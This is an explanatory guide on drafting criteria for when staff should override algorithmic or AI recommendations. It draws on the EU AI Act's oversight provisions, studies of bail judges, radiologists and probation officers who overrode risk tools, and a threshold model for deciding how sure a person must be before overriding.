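# Writing usable criteria for when humans should override an AI recommendation

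## What an override criterion is and what it must specify

An override criterion is a written condition under which a person should, may or must not depart from an automated system's recommendation. Hospitals, courts, airlines and public offices use systems that recommend an action and leave the final decision to a member of staff. Many of these institutions allow staff to reject a recommendation but do not tell them when to do so. Written criteria would give staff that guidance, but they could also change who is blamed for bad decisions without improving any decisions.

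Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service let client advisors override a profiling algorithm but gave them no clear guidelines on when or how to do so. The algorithm used data such as age, education and work history to sort each job seeker into one of three categories, which determined the level of support. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the case in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Advisors also had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

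Suppose such an advisor meets a woman whom the algorithm has placed in a category that gets little support, partly because of a three-year gap in her work history. She explains that she spent those years nursing her father, who has since died. The advisor now has private information, meaning relevant facts that the system did not use. Advisors will disagree about whether this is a reason to change her category, and either decision would be within the rules.

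A recommendation proposes an action, whereas a prediction estimates what is likely. An override is a human decision to do something other than what the system recommended. The Polish category was a recommendation because it came with a level of support. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that predicted whether a person's risk of reoffending was low, moderate or high. Officers still had to choose between custody and rehabilitation, though according to the EDPS they frequently relied on the grade. Such a force cannot write an override criterion until it decides which action belongs to each grade, because until then officers have no definite recommendation to override.

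Override criteria can work alongside judgment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight so that "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" can each call for a person to step in. A discretionary override is one that a person makes on their own judgment when no listed condition applies.

### Four possible results

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or override it, so each case ends in one of four ways. In the table, three invented offices handle the same 1,000 cases. The system is right in 900 of them and wrong in 100. Each case has only two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

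| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation, followed | 880 | 810 | 745 |
| Right recommendation, overridden | 20 | 90 | 155 |
| Wrong recommendation, followed | 20 | 90 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendation, overridden | 80 | 10 | 95 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Override accuracy | 80% | 10% | 38% |
| Correct final decisions | 960 | 820 | 840 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate: people override 10% of recommendations at each. With no overrides, each office would have made 900 correct decisions. Overriding added 60 correct decisions at Office A and lost 80 at Office B, whose figures are what one would expect if its staff chose a tenth of cases at random to override. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the offices apart. Override accuracy, the share of overrides that led to a better decision than the recommendation would have,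 distinguishes them. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, which they seldom are, overriding improves results only when override accuracy exceeds one half.

Catching errors is not enough either. Office C's staff miss only five of the 100 wrong recommendations, the fewest of the three offices, but they still make 60 fewer correct decisions than an office that never overrides.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight as signal detection, the task of picking out a signal (here, a wrong output) from noise. The theory separately measures how well people can tell signal from noise and how much evidence they want before they act. Office B's staff cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. Office C's staff can do so nearly as well as Office A's (about 2.6 against 2.9 on the theory's usual scale, where 0 means guessing),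 but they override on much weaker evidence. Office B therefore needs conditions that point to real errors, while Office C needs a higher threshold for overriding.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which recommendations were wrong, but in some cases that depends on who is judging. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring tool whose provider requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold would not bind the overseer either, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law, and courts applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics.

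People can trust AI recommendations too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which leads people to follow wrong recommendations. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a human's, which can lead people to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can also lead people to discount sound outputs. A criterion that lists only reasons to override may well have the same effect.

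### The parts of a criterion

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, with entries for the signals an overseer receives, the decision thresholds, the overseer's authority, the escalation route and the recorded rationale. A single override criterion is narrower in scope and needs six parts. The right-hand column fills them in with an invented rule for the advisor and the woman with the gap in her work history.

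| Part | Question it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observable condition | What must the person see? | A gap of more than one year in the work history, which the job seeker spent caring for a relative |
| Evidence required | What is enough to establish it? | A letter from a doctor or care service that covers the period |
| Action to take instead | What happens in place of the recommendation? | Assign the category with the next higher level of support |
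| Who may take it | Whose decision is it? | The client advisor, without a manager's approval |
| Time allowed | By when? | Within five working days of the interview |
| Record to keep | What goes on file? | The original category, the new one, the letter and the date |

An override criterion must specify the replacement action, which drafters easily neglect because "do not follow the system" sounds complete. An advisor who rejects one of three categories must still choose between the other two, and can replace one mistake with another. Gaube and colleagues work through a medical example in which a tool scans head CT images for bleeding and staff can respond to problems in several ways. A radiologist who finds one wrong output changes that patient's report. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report to the vendor.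 Only the radiologist's step is an override in the strict sense; the other responses change how the hospital uses the tool from then on.

Naming who may act also matters more than it seems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, writing down the roles and thresholds revealed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. The record has to contain both the system's recommendation and the person's decision, and somebody has to add the outcome later if it becomes known. Otherwise, the override rate is the only measure in the lower half of the first table that the office can compute.

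A condition also needs a verb that shows whether the override is required, allowed or forbidden. "Must override" removes the advisor's choice, so once the letter is on file, leaving the category unchanged is a breach. "May override" keeps the choice with the advisor but settles in advance that changing the category is legitimate, which would have given advisors some support in offices where managers frowned on changes. "Must not override" rules out a reason, such as the job seeker's rudeness or the month's budget running low. "Should" is ambiguous, because one reader takes it as "must" and another as "may". In the hiring case, "must" would have stopped a selection at 75% and "may" would have left the decision to the employer. No list covers every case, so the drafter also has to state whether staff may override at their discretion in cases the list omits.

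### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require that people be able to override AI systems in many settings, but it leaves almost entirely open when they should do so. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers (broadly, the companies that develop the systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and stop the system safely. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

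The article does not specify what would justify an override. It sets no standard of evidence and names no situation in which an overseer must or must not override. It mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, correcting too much. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may give providers an incentive to design systems that lead overseers to overcorrect.

The EU AI Act is more exact about systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule is a criterion for accepting an output, with inaction as the default, but the Act does not define what counts as verification.

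Article 26 adds that deployers, the organisations that use a system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In a chapter that Universiteit Leiden (2026) announced in May, Melanie Fink groups the Act's requirements under the overseer's authority, working environment and comprehension of the system. These requirements all concern the overseer's position, so an advisor could meet every one and still not know whether a gap in a work history is a reason to disagree with a recommendation.

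As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. The rules cover systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

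Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Johann Laux had said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February that everyone accepts that a human should reduce the risks, but "how are we doing this?" In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements. Until those appear, an institution that wants override criteria has to write its own.

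### Assumptions about the overseer

In September 2025 the EDPS set out twelve common assumptions about human oversight that it considers too optimistic. One is that overseers know what to do, which a written criterion directly addresses. Judges and police in the Basque Country, for example, have used a scale to predict severe partner violence, but many reportedly had too little training to interpret its results and were unsure how to use the scores in their decisions.

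A criterion can only partly secure the authority that overseers are assumed to have. People hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct, and a clear "may" can reduce that fear if managers respect it. But it can't give overseers a power they lack. When England's exam regulator standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also doubts that overseers have workable means to intervene, or that explanations reliably help them. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy dropped significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Anyone drafting the "evidence required" part of a criterion therefore has a reason not to accept the system's own explanation as proof that it is right.

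Overseers may also be unable to do the task an override criterion gives them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers automate a job because the machine does it better, and then ask the operator to check the machine. Even a well-written criterion is no use if the overseer isn't paying attention. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been watching a television show.

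The EDPS chose these failures to illustrate its points, so they don't show how often oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also note examples in which operators caught a system's errors. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from their work: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role.

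Intentions are the hardest of these to write into a rule. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume and many employees approved notices without proper review. The EU's Joint Research Centre later ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A criterion that protects applicants at the employer's expense would have to work against that tendency.

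## Choosing conditions that pick out real errors

The observable condition is the hardest part of an override criterion to write, because it has to identify cases in which the system is wrong. People can improve on a recommendation by using private information that the system lacks, or by weighing the same facts more skilfully than the system does. Research on prediction gives little reason to expect that people will weigh the facts more skilfully, so the search for conditions should start with private information.

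### Meehl's broken leg

The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In his 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, a sociologist uses an equation based on age, academic specialty and introversion to predict a 0.90 probability that a professor will go to the cinema that night. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg, and any sensible sociologist would abandon the equation's prediction. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the sociologist's sample.

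Meehl explained that this case is easy because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, a broken leg keeps nearly everyone from moving about, whatever their age or profession, and nobody needs a disputed theory to see why. He doubted that psychologists often had facts as good as that. When psychologists disagree with the formula, he advised, they should follow their own judgment if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

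The case of the job seeker who spent three years nursing her father meets only some of Meehl's tests. A letter can confirm that she was caring for him, and the algorithm's data included the gap but not the reason for it. But the advisor needs evidence, rather than sympathy, to determine whether former carers take longer to find work than other people with the same gap.

Extra information alone has rarely helped people predict better than a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies that compared human predictions about health or behaviour with those of a formula, table or other mechanical rule. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the people in 8, while the other 64 showed little difference. In most of the studies, the people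 had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more information than the people. Grove and Meehl hoped to find a field or profession in which people did better, but the eight studies that favoured people had nothing obvious in common.

The additional material can be of little use. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from an aptitude test, school grades, interest and personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude test and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

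These studies compare a person's forecast with a formula's, whereas someone who can override a recommendation starts from it and departs from it only occasionally. A person who overrode the formula only in broken-leg cases, where they knew a decisive fact it didn't account for, could still beat the formula.

Staff often object that statistics describe groups, while they deal with one individual. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will play only once. Grove and Meehl concede that deciding which group a person belongs to is difficult, since each grouping gives a different probability. A drafter therefore cannot use "this case is different" as a condition for overriding a recommendation. The drafter has to name the difference,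 and somebody has to show that recommendations are wrong more often when it is present.

### Bail judges who reject an algorithm's advice

American bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and many see an algorithm's recommendation first. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The report also included facts the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer noted.

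The judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They overrode 18% of its recommendations, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Override accuracy is difficult to compute from such records. A judge may override because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's cutoff, even if she agrees about who is risky. Also, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

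Angelova and colleagues remove the effect of leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the comparison group is the 85% with the lowest risk scores. The judge chose worse than the algorithm if misconduct is more common among the people the judge released than it would be in the comparison group. Misconduct here means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

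The comparison group includes some people whom the judge detained, so its misconduct rate has to be estimated. The court's rota assigns judges to cases almost at random, so judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants. If a judge releases nearly everyone below a given risk score, the misconduct rate among those released should therefore be close to the rate if the whole group were released. For each cutoff, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, fitted a straight line and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. The line gave 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The estimates at other cutoffs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

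They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the judges had released the same number of people in order of their risk scores. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released defendants at random, though this estimate is much less certain (its standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90%). Both percentages describe the judges as a group, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to reliably identify which ones did better.

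The result does not seem to come from judges caring more about serious crimes than about missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges' legal objective is also unusually clear in this setting, because the law there lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main finding.

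The remaining 10% of judges improved on the algorithm, so private information can be worth using. The researchers compared judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest. Both groups overrode about equally often and at the same risk scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts already in the score, but they used other facts differently. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They paid less attention to aggravating factors and to charges of violence against an adult, which did predict it.

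The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing about another person's arrest for homicide or a similarly serious crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. They also used conditions such as supervision or drug treatment more often, and money bail less often. The groups did not differ in years of experience or in having a law degree, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. These results do not support reserving overrides for an institution's most senior staff.

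Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the judges' behaviour suggestive, but a drafter can still use it to identify possible conditions. An aggravating factor that a pretrial officer has recorded is a candidate for a "may override" condition, while a missing telephone number and a judge's memory of a shocking case earlier in the week are candidates for "must not override".

### Context in medical diagnosis

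Doctors often know things about a patient that an image does not show. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, the predictions made a correct decision more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the context. Agarwal's team found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own readings and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

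In a 2026 reader study of ear disease, clinicians diagnosed cases with the help of AI recommendations. They rejected 104 recommendations, and 33 of their final diagnoses in those cases were correct, so at most 32% of the overrides replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one. The other 71 overrides may not all have done harm, because a diagnosis has more than two options and the AI may also have been wrong in some of those cases.

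### Listed conditions in US federal probation

The judges and doctors in these studies relied on their own judgment. Probation officers in the US federal courts can override for reasons on an official list or for their own reasons, so their records are the best natural test of written conditions.

Federal probation officers score each person they supervise with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 items on criminal history, work and education, drugs and alcohol, social networks and attitudes. The total, from 0 to 18, places the person in one of four levels that guide how intensively officers supervise. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes when an officer may choose a different level. A "policy" override is allowed if the person has a sex-offence conviction, shows a pattern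 of persistent violence, has signs of severe mental illness, or is young with an extensive criminal history. An override on other grounds is discretionary, and the officer must justify it fully in writing. A supervisor must approve both types.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) analysed the records of 259,571 people first assessed between 2012 and 2017, and counted new arrests over the following 24 months. Officers overrode the PCRA level for 27,480 people, or 10.6%, which is close to the 10% ceiling that some developers of such tools suggest. About 99% of the overrides raised the level. Officers moved down 33 of the roughly 22,000 people whom the tool put in the highest level.

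Cohen and colleagues measured predictive accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The researchers calculated the AUC twice for the people with overrides, first using the tool's risk levels and then the officers'.

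| Type of override | People | Moved to the highest level | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed: sex offence | 12,321 | 93% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Listed: other conditions | 1,931 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 31% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 62% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Accuracy fell for every type of override, including those based on officially listed conditions. Overrides under the sex-offence condition reduced accuracy far more than those based on officers' own judgment. The other listed conditions reduced it slightly less (0.03 versus 0.04), but that group is small and the difference is too slight to support a conclusion. The types also cover different people, so the table can't show how officers would have handled the sex-offence cases without a list.

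The sex-offence condition failed because it treated almost everyone alike. The tool placed 5,596 of these people at the lowest level, 4,201 at the next and 2,523 at the third, and their arrest rates rose with each level, from 6.5% to 16.2% to 25.0%. Officers then moved 11,502 of them to the top level. The published counts imply that almost nine in ten pairs, drawn as described above, would then be tied at the same level. The condition was easy to observe and prove, but it picked out people with a type of conviction, whether or not the tool had misjudged their risk.

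More than half of the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides concerned things the PCRA already measures, including substance abuse, criminal history, employment and failure to comply with supervision. Officers most often cited drug or alcohol problems, which appeared in 25% of the justifications that the researchers could classify. An officer might raise someone a whole level because of a drug problem that had already added a point to their score. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. It resembles the radiologists' mistake of treating an AI's reading and their own as separate evidence.

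An officer could reply that the tool gives drug problems too little weight. That may be true, but it is a claim about everyone with a drug problem, and it can be tested against past records. If it holds up, the remedy is to change the tool's weights.

Some justifications were not about risk. Officers raised people's levels because they had to monitor those people's location or collect fines from them, tasks that take up an officer's time without making a new crime more likely. Cohen and colleagues had already reported this from earlier records in their 2016 article. A drafter could list such reasons under "must not" and give officers another way to claim the hours these tasks take.

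The studies of other risk tools that Cohen and colleagues review had mostly similar results. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo reported in 2012 that Canadian officers overrode 35% of assessments for people convicted of sex crimes and 15% for others, and that the overrides made prediction worse on every measure of reoffending. In Guay and Parent's 2018 Canadian study, officers lowered more risk levels (144) than they raised (93). The AUC for the people whose levels they changed still fell, so excessive caution cannot be the whole explanation. McCafferty's 2015 study of 11,008 young people in Ohio found a drop in accuracy that was too small to rule out chance. Officers had overridden only 7% of assessments, which may have made any effect hard to detect.

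### When a condition has another aim

Defenders of the sex-offence rule can object that the AUC in this study counts all new arrests alike, whether for a petty misdemeanour or for rape. Placing people with sex-offence convictions under close supervision may be meant to prevent a rare and very grave crime, so the rule could be worth keeping even if it ranks people badly by their chance of being arrested for anything. The 2016 article by Cohen and colleagues also says that policy recommended the top level as a starting point while officers reviewed each case thoroughly, which makes the placement a precaution rather than a prediction that the person is likely to reoffend.

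The evidence on severity is thinner than the evidence on arrests in general, but it does not favour the rule. In 2016, Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdottir studied 388 young offenders in Canada, 204 of whom had committed sex offences. Overrides made the risk levels worse at predicting violent, sexual and non-violent reoffending. The federal rule was also based partly on a belief that a general tool could not predict reoffending by people convicted of sex offences. Cohen later showed that the PCRA could predict general and violent reoffending in this group, and that many people in it had lower arrest rates than others under supervision. Unlike the study of bail by Angelova and colleagues, none of these studies weights crimes by the harm they cause.

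Another possible explanation is that close supervision prevented crimes. People at the top level would then have fewer arrests, and a successful override would look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate among people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But the two rates had to match, because they count the same arrests among the same people.

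The 2016 results are more informative. People with overrides had new arrests at about the same rate as others at their original risk level. Either the officers had detected no additional risk and the extra supervision made no difference, or they had detected some and the supervision offset it almost exactly. The first explanation is simpler, but it would take something like a randomized trial to determine which is right.

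By 2020 the federal probation system had changed the rule to require officers to complete a thorough background investigation before assigning a supervision level to anyone convicted of a sex offence. The new rule is still cautious, but it no longer presumes that everyone in the group belongs at the highest supervision level. In mid-2017 the system had also built a separate assessment of violence into its supervision levels, so that the recommendation itself took some account of serious harm. Cohen and colleagues left the question of whether officers changed their behaviour to later research.

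They did not recommend abolishing overrides, even after these results. Officers who could not override might ignore the levels or adjust the scores to get the level they wanted, and then the records would no longer show where officers disagreed with the tool.

### Checking a condition against past records

An institution can test a proposed condition before anyone uses it. Grove and Meehl point out that people who make predictions every day need only have someone tally the hits and misses, a job they thought a supervised clerk could do. They say a few hundred cases are enough to show how well a method works.

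For the rule about the job seeker with a gap in her work history, suppose the office has records of 1,200 people whom the algorithm placed in the low-support category and whose advisors left them there. The office first decides what the condition is for and what counts as a wrong recommendation. Here it counts a recommendation as wrong if the person was still out of work a year later, which was true of 240 of the 1,200, or 20%. A clerk then sorts the cases by what the files contained at the time of the decision. The clerk ignores notes added later, because an advisor may ask about family duties only after someone has failed to find work.

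| Work history | Cases | Wrong recommendations | Share wrong | Net gain from overriding all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of over a year, caring for a relative | 60 | 39 | 65% | +18 |
| Gap of over a year, any other reason | 240 | 45 | 19% | −150 |
| No gap of over a year | 900 | 156 | 17% | −588 |

The last column shows the number of wrong recommendations staff would correct minus the number of right ones they would overturn. This measure is appropriate only if overturning a right recommendation does as much harm as following a wrong one. Overriding for every carer would correct 39 wrong recommendations and overturn 21 right ones.

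The broader condition "any gap of over a year" would catch 84 wrong recommendations instead of 39, but it would also overturn 216 right ones, for a net loss of 132. In those 300 cases, 28% of the recommendations were wrong, against 20% overall, but the table shows that this difference comes mostly from the carers. Without them, people with a gap do hardly worse than people without one, presumably because the algorithm already takes gaps into account. Only the reason for the gap is private information. A probation service could make the same comparison between people with similar scores to see whether drug problems deserve more weight than its tool gives them.

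The clerk should also apply the replacement action to the old cases and check the outcome for each person. If the federal probation system had done this with its sex-offence condition, it would have found that the condition would put groups with arrest rates of 6.5% and 25.0% at the same level.

Sixty cases are not many. With 39 wrong out of 60, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 52% to 76%, which is only just above one half at the low end. With 13 wrong out of 20, the share is still 65%, but the interval runs from 43% to 82%, and the condition might well do more harm than good. Luck plays a larger part if the drafter tried twenty conditions and kept the one with the best figures. The office should therefore choose the condition on one year's records and check it on another's. If the second year contains 44 carers and 25 wrong recommendations, the net gain is six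 cases, so the condition still passes, but by less than in the first year.

The records also don't show what would have happened if advisors had followed the recommendations they overrode. Angelova and colleagues faced the same problem with detained defendants. Suppose advisors had already moved another 30 carers to a higher level of support, so nobody knows how they would have fared without it. The share of wrong recommendations for carers could then be anywhere from 39 out of 90 (43%), if all 30 original recommendations were right, to 69 out of 90 (77%), if all were wrong. At 43%, the condition fails.

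Such limits can be too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues tried the most and least favourable assumptions on their bail data, the possible share of judges doing worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. They needed the near-random assignment of judges to narrow that range. An office that allocates job seekers to advisors by rota could do something similar by looking at the advisors who rarely override. Even then, the check shows only that these people did badly with low support, not that more support would have helped them.

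If a condition keeps passing the test, the office could add the fact to the algorithm's inputs. Grove and Meehl suggest improving formulas this way, and Angelova and colleagues recommend it for the private information that the better judges used. For very rare conditions, the records will contain too few cases to test. Meehl's sociologist, for example, had no broken legs in the sample. A drafter can then only ask, as Meehl did, whether anyone can verify the fact, whether its effect is close to certain, and whether it holds for nearly everyone.

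## Setting how sure a person must be before overriding

Most observable conditions make an error more likely without proving one. In the job office's records, even the recommendations for carers were right in about a third of cases. A drafter has to decide how likely an error must be before a person overrides, which depends on how much harm is done by overriding a correct recommendation and by accepting a wrong one.

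### Deriving the threshold

Let q be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, given everything the person sees. Overriding a wrong recommendation avoids a loss of G, overriding a right one causes a loss of H, and every override costs c in time and paperwork. The average gain from overriding is therefore qG − (1 − q)H − c, which is above zero when

q > (H + c) / (G + H).

Suppose a hospital tool recommends sending a patient home. Keeping the patient in avoids a loss of 10 if the tool is wrong (G = 10) and causes a loss of 2 if it is right (H = 2). Overriding adds no loss of its own (c = 0), so the threshold is 2/12, or one in six. Among six patients at the threshold, a doctor who overrides avoids a loss of 10 for one and causes a loss of 2 for each of the other five, so she breaks even. If each override also took up staff time worth 1, the threshold would rise to 3/12, or one in four.

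With a threshold of one in six, a doctor can be right to override even if most of her overrides are mistaken. The earlier break-even accuracy of one half is the special case where G = H and c = 0. The threshold also depends on what the tool recommends. If it recommends admission, overriding it risks the larger loss, so G is 2, H is 10 and the threshold is five in six. A single threshold for both recommendations would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

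The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to calculate how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Few clinicians use it, partly because its thresholds look implausibly different from the ones they act on. The formula also assumes that the losses don't change with the probability, which is false if, for example, the most obvious errors are also the most harmful.

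G should include only the loss that an override removes. With the hospital's figures, the job office would have to override every low-support recommendation, because even among people with no gap in their work history, 17.3% of recommendations were wrong, just above the threshold of 16.7%. An office that believed those figures should change the algorithm's cutoff instead of writing override criteria. But if extra support helps only one in four of the people who would otherwise stay out of work, G falls from 10 to 2.5, the threshold rises to 44%, and only the recommendations for carers are wrong often enough to override.

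Staff may also face personal consequences that the institution would not count. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who is penalized for relying on AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty matters as much to her as ten percentage points of accuracy, she keeps her own answer whenever she is more than 70% sure of it. When she is between 70% and 80% sure, she therefore keeps her answer even though the AI is more likely to be right. In the Polish job offices, some managers discouraged overrides, which pushed staff toward accepting the AI's recommendation.

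### How telling a warning sign must be

Whether a warning sign raises q above the threshold depends on how often the system errs. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that a recommendation is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. A threshold of one in six means odds of 1 to 5. If the system errs in 5% of cases, the odds before anyone looks for a sign are 1 to 19. The sign multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common it is among wrong recommendations as among right ones. To bring q to the threshold, the sign needs a likelihood ratio of at least 19/5, or 3.8.

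If a new version of the system errs in only 1% of cases, the starting odds of an error are 1 to 99, and the sign must be 19.8 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases with each version when a sign appears on 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 4.

| | Old version (5% wrong) | New version (1% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
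| Wrong recommendations with the sign | 20 | 4 |
| Right recommendations with the sign | 95 | 99 |
| Share wrong when the sign is present | 17.4% | 3.9% |
| Loss avoided by overriding (10 each) | 200 | 40 |
| Loss caused by overriding (2 each) | 190 | 198 |
| Net gain | +10 | −158 |

The same criterion that was barely worth having before now does far more harm than good, so the office needs to recheck its criteria whenever the model changes. Rechecking now takes more records than before, because 1,000 cases contain only ten errors.

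An update may also change how well the sign distinguishes wrong recommendations from right ones. If developers give the new version the facts behind the sign, the sign may become equally common among both, which would make it useless. If the update mainly removes errors that lacked the sign, the sign could become more informative. The criterion in this example would still fail, because the sign appears on 10% of right recommendations and so can be at most ten times as common among wrong ones.

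Some override rules rely on the system's stated probability, and an update can make those rules unreliable too. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) compares keeping the old threshold after retraining with choosing a new one. If the retrained model overstates every risk but still ranks the cases correctly, it does worse with the old threshold but no worse with a new one. Changing the threshold cannot fix a ranking that has deteriorated. Staff may not notice either problem. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

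### Evidence that the system has already used

People misjudge q when they count shared evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal's study and the federal probation officers did. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much this can matter. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The chance of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two independent flags. But if both flags come from the same shadow on a scan, the chance is still 6.5%.

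A doctor who treats when the probability of disease reaches 50% would then treat someone who is probably healthy, and would see no reason to override the AI. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that combining probabilities wrongly does harm only when it changes the action. The mistake would therefore not harm the decision of a doctor who treats at 5%, because that doctor would act the same way without it.

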